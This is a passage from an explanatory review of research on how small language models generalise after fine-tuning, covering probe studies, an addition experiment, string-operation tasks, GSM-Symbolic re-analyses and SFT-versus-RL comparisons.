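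Laubrock trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on a model's internal states and compared them with the model's answers. The table shows how often Gemma 3 4B ranked a pair of items correctly, where chance is 50%. The percentages are converted from Laubrock's sensitivity scores (d′), which are shown in brackets.

| Judgment | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Author of chat messages | 44% (−0.21) | 31% (−0.72) |
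| Author of newspaper segments | 63% (0.48) | 41% (−0.34) |
| Author of textbook summaries | 50% (0.01) | 36% (−0.49) |
| Truth of negated statements | 52% (0.06) | 99% (3.46) |

Probes did far better on authorship, with median scores across the models equivalent to 83%, 97% and over 99% on the three kinds of text. On negated statements, Gemma's probe was almost perfect both before and after post-training. Post-training made the answers worse on authorship and fixed them on negated statements, although the information was present throughout. The fix is a little uncertain for Gemma, because the base model assigned little probability to "True" and "False".

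Across all six models, authorship judgments got worse in 14 of 18 comparisons. In two larger models with published checkpoints, Laubrock traced the change on the textbook summaries to SFT. Swapping internal states between versions showed that, from layer 14 of 32 onwards, the change came from how the models processed the question and answer cue after the text. In the lower layers of one model, how it processed the text itself also contributed.

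Five of the six post-trained models also overreacted to stated odds. When the prompt says that 80% of the texts are by AI instead of 20%, an ideal judge's odds of answering "AI" rise 16-fold. The base models' odds rose by a factor of 1.2 to 4, while those of the five post-trained models rose by a factor of about 40 to more than 50,000. This fits the extreme confidence that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured.

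To test whether training data can set the direction of such changes, Laubrock fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news texts. Adding the labels raised the share of newspaper pairs in the right order from 48% to 94%, but lowered the share for chat messages from 51% to 34%. Laubrock concludes that the model learned from the labels to use information it already had. It may also have learned a new link between certain words and the label "AI", since a classifier based on word frequencies alone did about as well as the probes.

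The signs that identified AI writing in news led to the wrong answer in chats. Refusal training could have the same problem if a model learns to recognise hard questions by signs that hold for only one kind of test. Terven and colleagues' adapter, trained on TriviaQA, did worse on a second set of factual questions than it would have done by declining every question.

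## Failures on altered problems

Skills in arithmetic and reasoning can also fail when a problem changes, and what a failure means depends on the type of change. The change may affect only the wording and numbers, as when a problem about Anna's 12 apples becomes one about Omar's 340 stamps. It may make the problem longer, with more digits or more steps of the same kind. Or it may require a different procedure, such as applying a discount only above a certain total. Many tests combine two of these changes.

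### Adding longer numbers

Addition is the simplest case because only the length of the numbers changes. For a Stanford course in 2025, a student trained two of Hugging Face's SmolLM2 chat models to add. The student trained the 135-million-parameter model on about 15,000 sums with numbers of up to 4 digits and tested it on numbers of 3 to 7 digits. The 360-million-parameter model was trained on about 18,000 sums with numbers of up to 10 digits and tested on numbers of 5 to 20 digits.

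The student's report compares several methods, including SFT on the answers alone and SFT on longhand working, which adds the columns from right to left and writes down each carried digit. It also tests RL, either alone or after some SFT, with partial credit for answers that were nearly right.

On numbers as long as those in training, training on longhand addition worked about as well as training on answers alone, and the smaller model was almost perfect at 3 and 4 digits. Its accuracy fell steeply on longer numbers, and neither model learned longhand addition that worked well with even one extra digit. Training on answers alone gave by far the best results on longer numbers.

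One failure on a longer sum suggests that the smaller model had learned the individual steps of addition but not how to find the next column. Asked for 211,367 + 637,560, it added the ones and tens correctly, then skipped the hundreds and thousands, added the two leftmost columns and stopped. It wrote only four steps, the most it had seen in training, for a sum that needed six. Each one-digit addition was correct, so the failure did not come from a gradual build-up of small errors.

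Written steps seem to help with letter counting, but Karpathy's format separates and numbers the letters, which makes the next one easy to find. The longhand examples left the digits in two unbroken numbers, and the model had to find the next digit in each. Writing out the digits with their positions first might help, but the student didn't try this.

RL added little and didn't make the larger model more accurate. On long numbers, that model drifted towards answers of about the right length made up mostly of one digit, such as 98888888. RL after SFT on longhand brought the larger model's wrong answers closer to the correct ones but didn't increase the number it got right.

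This is a student report on very small models, so it deserves less weight than a full study. Both models had also already had post-training that included maths, and the larger one could already solve about 20% of five-digit sums. Training on answers alone may therefore have worked partly by improving a way of adding that the models already had.

### Two operations on strings of letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. They used two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the final answer.

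The models solved every problem that used a combination of operations from training. After training on three of the four possible combinations, they solved only 0.01% of problems that used the fourth, although they always got the intermediate string right. For example, a model that had never seen the replacement applied twice would turn ABCD into NOPQ and then move the first letter, as in a combination from its training. The 0.01% were solved by luck, because both operations give the same result on some strings, such as ANAN, which either one turns into NANA.

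The opposite error also occurred when models trained only on replacing and then moving were given problems with the order reversed. They got every intermediate string wrong but every final answer right, because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. Checking only the answers would have missed this error. With a third operation, for which the order does matter, accuracy on reversed problems was zero.

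Models trained on four-letter strings solved all new four-letter problems but none with two, three, five or six letters. They added or dropped letters so that their working stayed the same length as in training, much as the addition model kept to four steps. Changes in format also reduced performance, especially adding a meaningless token to the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues explain these failures by the difference between training and test data, and support this with a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

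R_test ≤ R_train + 2B · Δ + B · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

R_test is the expected loss on test problems, R_train the average loss on the n training examples and B the largest possible loss. Δ runs from 0, when the training and test data have the same distribution, to 1, when they don't overlap at all. For a new combination Δ is 1, so the right-hand side is at least 2B. But the loss can never exceed B, so in this case the theorem doesn't predict failure or rule out success, and the evidence has to come from experiments.

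Such models may not be representative of pretrained ones. Training on two operations in three combinations does little to make a model learn them as parts it can rearrange, whereas pretraining text combines a vast number of procedures in many ways. In the earlier string experiments, which used 24 functions, RL after SFT improved accuracy on nested problems.

Zhao and colleagues tested models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and all behaved similarly. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and saw the same trends. This is good evidence that narrow fine-tuning can produce a narrow skill even in a model with broad pretraining. But the pretrained models gave random answers on this task before fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to skills that a model has already partly learned in pretraining.

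The failure on new combinations was also easy to repair. The models learned a missing combination quickly once examples of it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data, so they evidently didn't have to relearn the operations.

### School problems with new names and numbers

In the best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made versions with one or two extra clauses that affect the answer, and versions with an irrelevant clause. They tested 25 models, with eight solved examples in the prompt. The table shows the results for three small Microsoft models.

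| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 53.0% | 41.4% | 23.3% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically. The drop in scores when names and numbers are changed is weak evidence for this. Their significance test treated the score on the original problems as exact, but Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, point out that a score on 100 questions is itself uncertain. Ivanova and colleagues' method gives 88 right answers out of 100 a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%, which includes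 the 82.1% that Phi-3.5-mini scored on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under these assumptions.

The new numbers also tend to be larger. One original problem has 62 toys, while its template allows only totals from 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how reliably Phi-3.5-mini adds numbers of different sizes. From this they estimated that the model would get all three sums in the problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, but it comes from only one of the 100 templates.

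In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the 25 models with a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Scores changed significantly for eight models, whereas chance alone would produce about one such change. Three of the eight are small: Gemma 2B, Phi-2 and Phi-3.5-mini.

The new versions have larger numbers overall, and adjusting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect was also no longer statistically significant under any of four other prompt styles. Phi-2 still showed it when answering in words but not when writing Python code for a computer to run. Its weakness may therefore have been arithmetic, as it was for Minder's model, which gave 58 as the sum of 23 and 58.

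### Extra clauses

Długosz and colleagues did not retest the problems with extra clauses, where the drops are much larger. More steps would lower accuracy even if each step were equally reliable, but Phi-3.5-mini's fall from 82.1% to 44.8% would then require about four times as many steps. Two extra clauses are unlikely to add that many. In one example, the two clauses turn a phone call charged at two rates into one charged at three, with a discount on bills over $10. The discount changes the procedure as well as lengthening it.

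Fine-tuning didn't solve these failures. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, made from different templates than the test problems. It then scored slightly higher on problems with one extra clause but lower on problems with two.

Irrelevant clauses hurt the two stronger models in the table even more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190. Both the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Subtracting the five could be a habit learned from school problems, in which nearly every number matters.

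If this failure is a habit, it is hard to override with a prompt. Including eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, without the irrelevant clause, didn't restore scores for several models, although some weaker models did much better. Each model gave only one answer per question, so the test can't show whether repeated sampling would have produced the right answer.

OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model of undisclosed size, scored 96.0% on the original problems and 94.0% when two clauses were added, so difficulty with longer problems is not inherent to language models. Adding irrelevant clauses, however, lowered its score to 77.4%. Both the original test and the new analysis cover only models from 2024 or earlier. Small models have since become much better at maths, so the scores in the table are a poor guide to how current small models would do.

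### New rules after SFT and after RL

Whether a skill carries over to a changed task may also depend on the training method. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared SFT and RL on an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that reads text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. In a navigation task, the model answered with compass directions in training but had to use "left" and "right" in the test.

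For each task, both methods started from the same model, which had already been through some SFT, and used the same amount of compute. The table shows accuracy under the new rules, measured per game for cards and per step for navigation.

| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
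| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

After SFT, the model's score under the new rules fell from 80.8% to 1.3%. It could probably still follow a route but, out of habit, kept answering with compass directions whatever the prompt asked for.

RL's gains under the new card rule were modest and depended on the number of checks and the amount of SFT beforehand. A checker responded to each answer, and the model could then try again. With ten checks, RL raised accuracy by 5.99 points in the text version, but with one check it added only 0.48. RL failed completely without SFT first, because the base model's rambling answers left nothing to reward, and it couldn't restore performance on new rules after too much SFT.

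The title *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* is therefore too sweeping. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which also studies models that read images, accepts that RL generalises better but attributes the gap to the data. It proposes closing the gap by filtering the SFT examples.

The evidence from small models shows no large advantage for RL. When six sizes of Qwen3 learned to call software functions, RL beat SFT on unfamiliar datasets by less than one point on average. In the student's addition experiment, SFT on answers alone generalised better than RL. The choice of examples also mattered a lot in that experiment, as SFT on longhand did far worse on long numbers than SFT on answers.

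### Comparing the drop with the starting model's

A model's failure on altered problems doesn't by itself show that training added nothing. Suppose a starting model solves 30% of the original problems and 10% of the altered ones, and training raises its score on the originals to 90%. If it now solves 40% of the altered problems, training has helped with both kinds, even though the gap between them has grown from 20 to 50 points. If it still solves 10%, none of the gain has carried over. If it solves 2%, training has made it worse at the altered problems, as SFT did in the navigation task. In the last two cases, the trained model's scores alone can't show whether the starting model was already brittle.

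A narrow skill can also be new. The 135-million-parameter model learned to write out longhand addition almost perfectly for numbers of up to four digits. The student didn't test whether the model could already do this before training, given solved examples in the prompt and many attempts. If it couldn't, training taught it a procedure, although one that works only on short numbers.

Base models can be just as sensitive to changes in a problem. The scores that Mirzadeh and colleagues published can't show whether post-training increases or reduces this sensitivity, because many entries are identical for the base and post-trained versions of a model. Gemma 2 2B and its post-trained version, for example, have the same score in five of seven columns, which is very unlikely for two different models.

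The new analysis by Długosz and colleagues is more useful here because it includes seven pairs of base and post-trained models. In three pairs, including the small Gemma 2B, new names and numbers significantly changed only the base model's score. In two pairs, they significantly changed only the post-trained model's score, and in the other two, neither score changed significantly. These results don't suggest that post-training generally makes models more brittle, but counting significant results is a crude comparison, since two models with similar drops can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.
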